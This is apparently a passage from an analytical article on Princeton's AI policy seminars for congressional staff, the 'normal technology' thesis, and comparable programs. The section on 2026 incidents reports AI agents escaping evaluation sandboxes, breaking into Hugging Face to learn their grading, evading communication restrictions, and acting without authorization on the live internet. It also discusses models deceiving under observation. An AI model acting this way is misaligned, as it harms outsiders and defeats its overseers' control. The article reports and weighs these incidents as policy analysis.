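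The safety section covers how AI could escape human control. More capable systems might gain more power, possibly enough that people could no longer stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep growing, so they want to limit a system's power by restricting what it can access, monitoring it and making its actions reversible. Researchers who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can contain a sufficiently capable system, and they put more hope in alignment, which means making the system act as its developers and users intend.

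The two Princeton researchers call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They expect companies to give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips broke traffic laws or stole to get them quickly, its maker would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

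Their policy advice follows from this uncertainty. They favor resilience, or preparing society to limit and recover from harm wherever it starts. They oppose nonproliferation, or restricting who can have powerful AI, because it is hard to enforce, concentrates the market and fails badly if a model leaks. Some resilience measures, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical experts in government, make sense on any view of AI. Others are a gamble, such as open models, which spread defensive tools and competition if AI is a normal technology but would make a superintelligence harder to control. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends such measures anyway, cautiously and with a readiness to change course.

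The thesis leaves plenty of room for regulation. According to a review in Jotwell, it is an argument only against what the two see as overly aggressive safety laws, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It does not apply to laws on deepfakes or lost jobs.

### The case against it

The economic half of the thesis has held up better than the safety half. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Thompson examined whether AI belongs in the same category as electricity and the car. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute reply, Thompson agrees that effects on jobs have been slow, since American unemployment was below 5% and employment and pay were rising even in occupations that seemed vulnerable. He disagrees about danger, because AI develops abilities that its makers did not foresee, and he thinks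 this can justify keeping some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organization to adopt AI.

People who expect rapid progress argue that an AI company can use its models to build better models without waiting for courts or hospitals to change how they work. If each generation speeds up work on the next, very powerful systems could arrive before institutions have adjusted to the current ones. The 2025 essay allows for this possibility but treats a gradual increase in automation as more likely. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) calls the framework correct "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI makes itself better. The thesis therefore depends on whether such a break will happen, which is the point in dispute. He adds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly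 put everyone out of work, which responds to the fear about jobs but not the fear about control of AI.

A further objection is that tests may not reveal what a system will do later. Prospect quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasting very fast progress, who describes current AIs telling users things that the systems apparently had the information to recognize as false. If a system behaves well only under observation, passing a series of harder tests does not make it safe to trust with real power. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and note that developers can examine a model's insides. Whether that is enough depends on whether developers' ability to inspect models will improve faster than models' ability to conceal, and nobody has shown that it will.

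### Capabilities and escaped agents in 2026

In June 2024, the month of the session, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI scaling myths*, which predicted that gains from making models bigger would run out at some point. The prediction soon became a poor guide to what AI could do, because developers also improved models through reinforcement learning and by giving them more computing time for each answer. In August 2026 the two reported that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, but they based this on two case studies, which are thin evidence about a technology that changes from month to month.

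Incidents in 2026 further challenged the thesis. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) recounts how hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Some other OpenAI agents communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions, and others attacked a software repository. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies disclosed more cases in September, and that OpenAI's involved American and Australian government websites.

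Schneier's *Entries Tagged "AI"* reproduces figures from the British government's AI Security Institute, which ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, or 8%, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. Unless Mythos 5 also had most of the runs, the choice of model made a large difference in the same setting, which is a reason not to rely mainly on the setting for safety.

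Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (2026) objects to calling AI agents "rogue" because the word makes them sound human and obscures important issues. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected unsafe systems to fail early tests. These agents did fail, but the tests themselves harmed outsiders because the agents could reach the internet.

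Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how uneven AI progress is, and so how quickly it could advance in a field like cybersecurity. Their confidence in companies is a little surprising, since Kapoor had warned in Ali's article, two months before the 2025 essay, that disavowing safety would encourage companies to take more risks. The 2025 essay had expected market forces to be the main check on AI. The Lau and colleagues roundup cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives, to keep releases on schedule, dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing.

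Kapoor and Narayanan still see the incidents mainly as a security failure. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that further money will do more good in control than in alignment. Many in the AI safety community expect alignment to get harder as agents learn to reason covertly, making incidents more frequent and more damaging. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the public learned of this behavior while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. That is reassuring only about the agents people caught, because an agent that hid its tracks well would not appear in the record. The incidents therefore cannot show how rare such agents are.

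Common ground has grown since 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how companies organize safety work. They consider control an unsolved problem that needs urgent investment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25. Four days later, leading companies signed a safety accord with President Trump that commits them to outside audits. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. One Republican senator, Josh Hawley, wrote to OpenAI about a planned Senate subcommittee investigation into its role in the Hugging Face attack, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

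## How the program was received and what influence it can have

Independent coverage of the precepts is thin. A July 2024 Bloomberg Law article about universities that teach AI to congressional staff mentioned the first two sessions. Its main news was a Johns Hopkins University session in Washington, and Stanford University's boot camp was due the following month. The article places Princeton in a small field of similar courses, but its one sentence on the precepts covers only dates, not the quality of the teaching.

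The other accounts come from Princeton. Princeton SPIA says how many rounds it has held and which departments sent people, but it quotes no participant and cites no survey, evaluation or policy change resulting from the program. None has turned up elsewhere either. In a press release republished by Mercer Times, apparently from March 2026, the school's dean, Amaney Jamal, says that Princeton SPIA "is leading the conversation" on AI's policy implications. This is a dean's praise for her own school, and the release mentions briefings and roundtables in Washington but not the precepts by name.

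Attendance is slightly better evidence of how the program was received. Princeton found participants for four rounds and invited graduates back for drinks with the winter group. Busy officials would probably not keep giving up two afternoons for a course with a bad reputation, though they may come as much for the contacts as for the teaching.

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated the lack of evidence in a footnote to *Tech policy is only frustrating 90% of the time*, where they write that citations more or less track scholarly influence, whereas policy influence usually happens without direct attribution and can take longer. A staffer who asks a vendor a better question because of a seminar has no reason to cite the seminar. Their paper on open models is an exception. According to the same post, Mozilla, Meta, Stability AI and the Center for Democracy and Technology all cited it in comments to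 the government.

Even a useful program might have no visible results, so their absence doesn't show whether this one is useful. Princeton could still look for effects by asking participants six months later what they did differently, or by having them assess a vendor's claim before and after the course. It hasn't published results from either kind of evaluation.

### Stanford, Johns Hopkins and R Street

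Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) runs the best-documented alternative. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 15 sessions for August 10–12, totaling 15.5 hours of teaching, more than three times as much as the precepts. Topics included chips, energy, classrooms, robots and national security. Staffers also visited a robotics center and a national laboratory. According to Tech Brew's *Hill staffers get schooled on AI*, the 2023 camp included a simulated National Security Council meeting about a crisis in the Taiwan Strait.

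The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, took a different approach with its 2025 *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*. It announced six two-hour sessions on Thursday evenings from September 18 to October 30, with one week off. Each session was to begin with a reception, followed by an off-the-record discussion on subjects such as cybersecurity, energy and public health.

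| Course | Length | Size | Audience | Declared viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton precepts | two afternoons, five weeks apart | about 18 to 25 | congressional staff and federal officials | non-partisan |
| Stanford boot camp | three days in California | 24 to 32 (2022–2024) | House and Senate staff | bipartisan, "human-centered" |
| Johns Hopkins session, July 2024 | met on a Friday; hours not found | about 50 | congressional staff | not found |
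| R Street fellowship | six evenings | not found | House and Senate policy staff | nonpartisan, "market-oriented" |

Stanford's program covers many subjects over three days away from the office, and staffers can see the technology where people build it. But they have to fly across the country, and most subjects get an hour with two or three speakers. The precepts cover much less, but they leave more time for argument and include the agency officials who would have to carry out a new law. Participants also go back to work between sessions, so they can try out an idea in May and report any problems with it in June.

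Johns Hopkins reached more people in one session than Princeton had places for in its first two rounds combined, but left each person less time to speak. R Street's weekly meetings give participants more chances to get to know each other than two afternoons do. The evening hours avoid most hearings but exclude people who have to be home by six.

Stanford's boot camp has also attracted staff from both parties. LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* (2024) counted 27 participants in 2024, including 13 from Republican offices and 13 from Democratic ones. The offices of Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both sent someone. For 2023, LegiStorm counted 32 participants, although Stanford HAI says 28. LegiStorm could count them because staff must disclose trips that private organizations pay for. Attending the precepts across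 town involves no trip, so no comparable record exists, and outsiders can't check whether Princeton's groups were as balanced.

### A randomized trial with congressional offices

In 2019 Crowley, Scott and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 96 congressional offices to test whether contact with researchers changes what the offices do. The trial concerned child and family policy, and they believe it was the first of its kind in Congress. *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021) describes it.

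Half of the design was a service called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration. A trained associate met an office's staff and asked what they were working on and what evidence they needed. The team then matched the office with researchers in that field and arranged meetings. It had trained these researchers in congressional work and the rules on lobbying. Staff could ask for a fact sheet, a briefing, a witness or comments on a draft bill. Offices in the control group received publicly available research materials instead. The trial also randomly assigned 226 researchers to either the service or a standard set of training materials.

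The team surveyed staff before the meetings and again about six months later. It also read the bills that the offices introduced in the six months after the service began. Of the 405 bills on children and families, 108 contained language about research.

| Outcome | Offices with the service, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Value placed on research for understanding an issue | 7% higher (p = 0.04) |
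| Value placed on research for deciding a specific policy | no clear difference (p = 0.77) |
| Value placed on research for defending or attacking a proposal | no clear difference (p = 0.36) |
| Introduced a child or family bill with research language | 23% more offices |
| Introduced a child or family bill without it | 21% fewer offices |
| Introduced any child or family bill | no difference |

The survey result is fragile because three independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 14% of the time even if the service had no effect. The result on bills is more convincing, because it comes from public records and the two groups had not differed in the six months before the trial. But the coders looked for references to research, so a bill that only called for a study could count. A bill's drafters can also misread a study they cite. The people who ran the trial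 had developed the service, so a replication by someone else would be useful.

Researchers in the control group became less active in policy over the period, while those who received the service showed no significant decline. Those who received it also learned more about lobbying rules and came to see policy work as more valuable to their own research. Seminars like Princeton's may therefore change the professors too, which fits CITP's hope of finding research ideas in Washington.

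Citing research might improve a bill's chances of becoming law. Writing in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Crowley and Scott report in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* that federal behavioral health bills citing scientific evidence were over three times as likely to become law. This correlation may not be causal, because offices that draft carefully may also be better at getting bills passed.

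The trial supports the precepts only indirectly. The service it tested responded to each office's request and helped with work already under way, whereas CITP chooses the cases and teaches a mixed class. An office could keep consulting its researchers, but the precepts end after two afternoons. Many of Princeton's participants work at agencies and don't introduce bills. AI policy also has far fewer evaluations to draw on than child policy, which has decades of them.

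Still, the one survey measure that changed was about understanding issues, which is close to what CITP means by giving people "frameworks". The trial makes it plausible that good contact with researchers can have such an effect, but it gives no reason to expect a 23% difference in bills after four hours and forty minutes of class.

The precepts would be more like the Research-to-Policy Collaboration if graduates kept taking questions to CITP's policy clinic. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that an earlier pilot of the Collaboration matched researchers with ten congressional offices and produced 79 requests for evidence, or about eight per office. Princeton could count requests from precept graduates in the same way, which would be a better measure of lasting influence than a list of departments.

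A randomized trial of the precepts would be harder because the classes are small. Suppose CITP had drawn lots for the 18 places in the first round and compared the class with 18 people who missed out. By the usual statistical standards, it could reliably have detected an effect only if the average graduate outscored about 83% of the others on a test. If all four rounds were pooled, the average graduate would need to outscore only about two-thirds of the others. A good course might achieve that on a test of its own material, but it probably wouldn't have that large an effect on anything as remote as legislation.

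### Seminars and permanent staff

Congress has far fewer experts of its own than it once had. Lenhart (2026), in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, shows that House committees employed 2,233 people in 1992 and 1,170 in 2023. Most of the loss came in one year, after Republicans won the House in 1994 and Speaker Newt Gingrich kept a promise to cut committee staff by a third. The number fell from 1,947 to 1,258.

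Lenhart, who worked in Congress as a technologist and aide, describes what a committee can do when it has enough staff. In a 16-month investigation of Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook, a House subcommittee received nearly 1.3 million documents and interviewed more than 240 people, including competitors and former employees. When the chief executives testified, the detail of the questions caught them off guard. A two-afternoon course can help someone write one of those questions, but it doesn't give a committee the staff to read that many documents.

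Congress also lost its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) calls for rebuilding it, because without it lawmakers depend on companies to explain new technology. Moran notes that six large technology companies now employ two lobbyists for every three members of Congress. According to Transformer, the office produced about 750 reports in 23 years and cost $22 million a year when it closed. The policy analyst Zach Graves estimates that a successor would cost closer to $100 million. Since 2019, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, has expanded its own technology assessment team from 49 people to more than 100.

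Neither Lenhart nor Moran discusses short courses, and Princeton doesn't offer the precepts as a substitute for staff. The courses can complement hiring, since new experts would also need to meet the agency officials in their field. But free outside help could make it easier for Congress to put off hiring. Kevin Kosar makes a similar point in Transformer about privately funded fellowships. He thinks they do good, but asks why Congress relies on the private sector for "brain power" it could hire itself. The same question applies to help from a university, even if universities have less at stake than Nvidia.

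Even if every place in four rounds had gone to a different House committee employee, the program would have reached at most about 8% of them, and many places went to other people. The program can improve the judgment of some individuals in useful positions, but Congress would have to pay for anything bigger.

### Who pays

In May 2026 an industry nonprofit called the ITI Institute flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days with executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that the group included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI. Four days after the aides returned, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft bill that would bar states from passing new AI rules for three years. The institute's parent organization,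 a trade association that lobbies for such a ban, praised the draft.

The timing is weak evidence of influence, though it looks bad. A 269-page draft could not have been written in four days, and it also included twice-yearly outside audits of large developers. The companies' access is a better reason for concern. They had three days of nearly undivided attention from the people who would work on the bill, and a critic of the bill would need an equally generous sponsor to get the same.

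Universities are also subject to commercial influence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke at Stanford's keynote dinner in 2026, and the closing conversation featured John Hennessy, who chairs the board of Google's parent company. Universities have their own interests too. In its welcome note, Stanford HAI told staffers that American leadership in AI requires sustained investment in academic research. Stanford would receive some of that money, though the claim may well be true.

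Princeton CITP says participation and refreshments are free, but Princeton's pages on the precepts don't say who pays for them. The university probably covers much of the cost by providing the rooms and the professors' time. An outside donor may also contribute. Princeton University's *Gift expands impact of Center for Information Technology Policy* (2018) announced an anonymous gift to create a technology and democracy program, including the policy clinic whose activities now include the precepts. This doesn't show that the gift pays for the precepts. The donor may have no interest in AI legislation, but outsiders can't check because they don't know who the donor is.

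House rules require more disclosure about trips. Sponsors must state on the House Ethics Committee's *Primary Trip Sponsor Form* who is paying, why they invited each House employee and what they will spend on transport, lodging and meals. They must also attach an hourly agenda. Universities have more freedom than companies, since a company that employs lobbyists can sponsor attendance only at a one-day event. A separate nonprofit without lobbyists can sponsor a longer trip, which may be why the ITI Institute, rather than its parent, took the aides to Austin.

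Princeton could voluntarily publish most of the same information about the precepts. A page listing the funders, budget and agenda would take an afternoon to write. The program costs so little that the page may contain nothing controversial, which would help the program's reputation.

### Non-partisan and neutral

CITP calls the precepts non-partisan, and its executive director, Tithi Chattopadhyay, describes the center in the Mercer Times release as "a neutral facilitator". A course is non-partisan if it doesn't favor a party, and nothing suggests that the precepts do. To be neutral, it must also give a fair hearing to the main positions on its subject, which in AI policy don't divide neatly along party lines. A program can be non-partisan without being neutral, as with R Street's fellowship, which R Street describes as both nonpartisan and market-oriented.

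Because R Street is open about its views, staffers who sign up know they will hear about competition and "the pitfalls of picking winners and losers", and they can discount what they hear accordingly. Someone who comes to a Princeton seminar expecting neutral experts may be less skeptical, even though two of the instructors have publicly argued against restricting powerful models and for treating AI as a normal technology.

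The choice of speakers matters more in a class on generative AI than in one on predictive AI. A skeptical participant can ask for a predictive model's error rate and compare it with that of a simple rule, but much of the argument about generative AI concerns systems that don't exist yet. A staffer who hears only from Narayanan and Kapoor could come to understand their case for resilience well but learn only a weak version of the case for slowing development.

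The format offers some protection against one-sided teaching. Participants talk for longer than the instructors lecture, many of them know the law better than their teachers do, and they hear from companies and advocacy groups all year. Salganik and Kshirsagar also have different training. But all the instructors CITP named for the first two rounds came from CITP, and colleagues who write together are unlikely to make the strongest case against each other's views.

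CITP could fix this by inviting a researcher who thinks people may lose control of AI to join one of the sessions on AI's future. It already brings outsiders into its briefings. It could also publish the case studies, so that people who didn't attend could see which facts the participants had when they began to argue.
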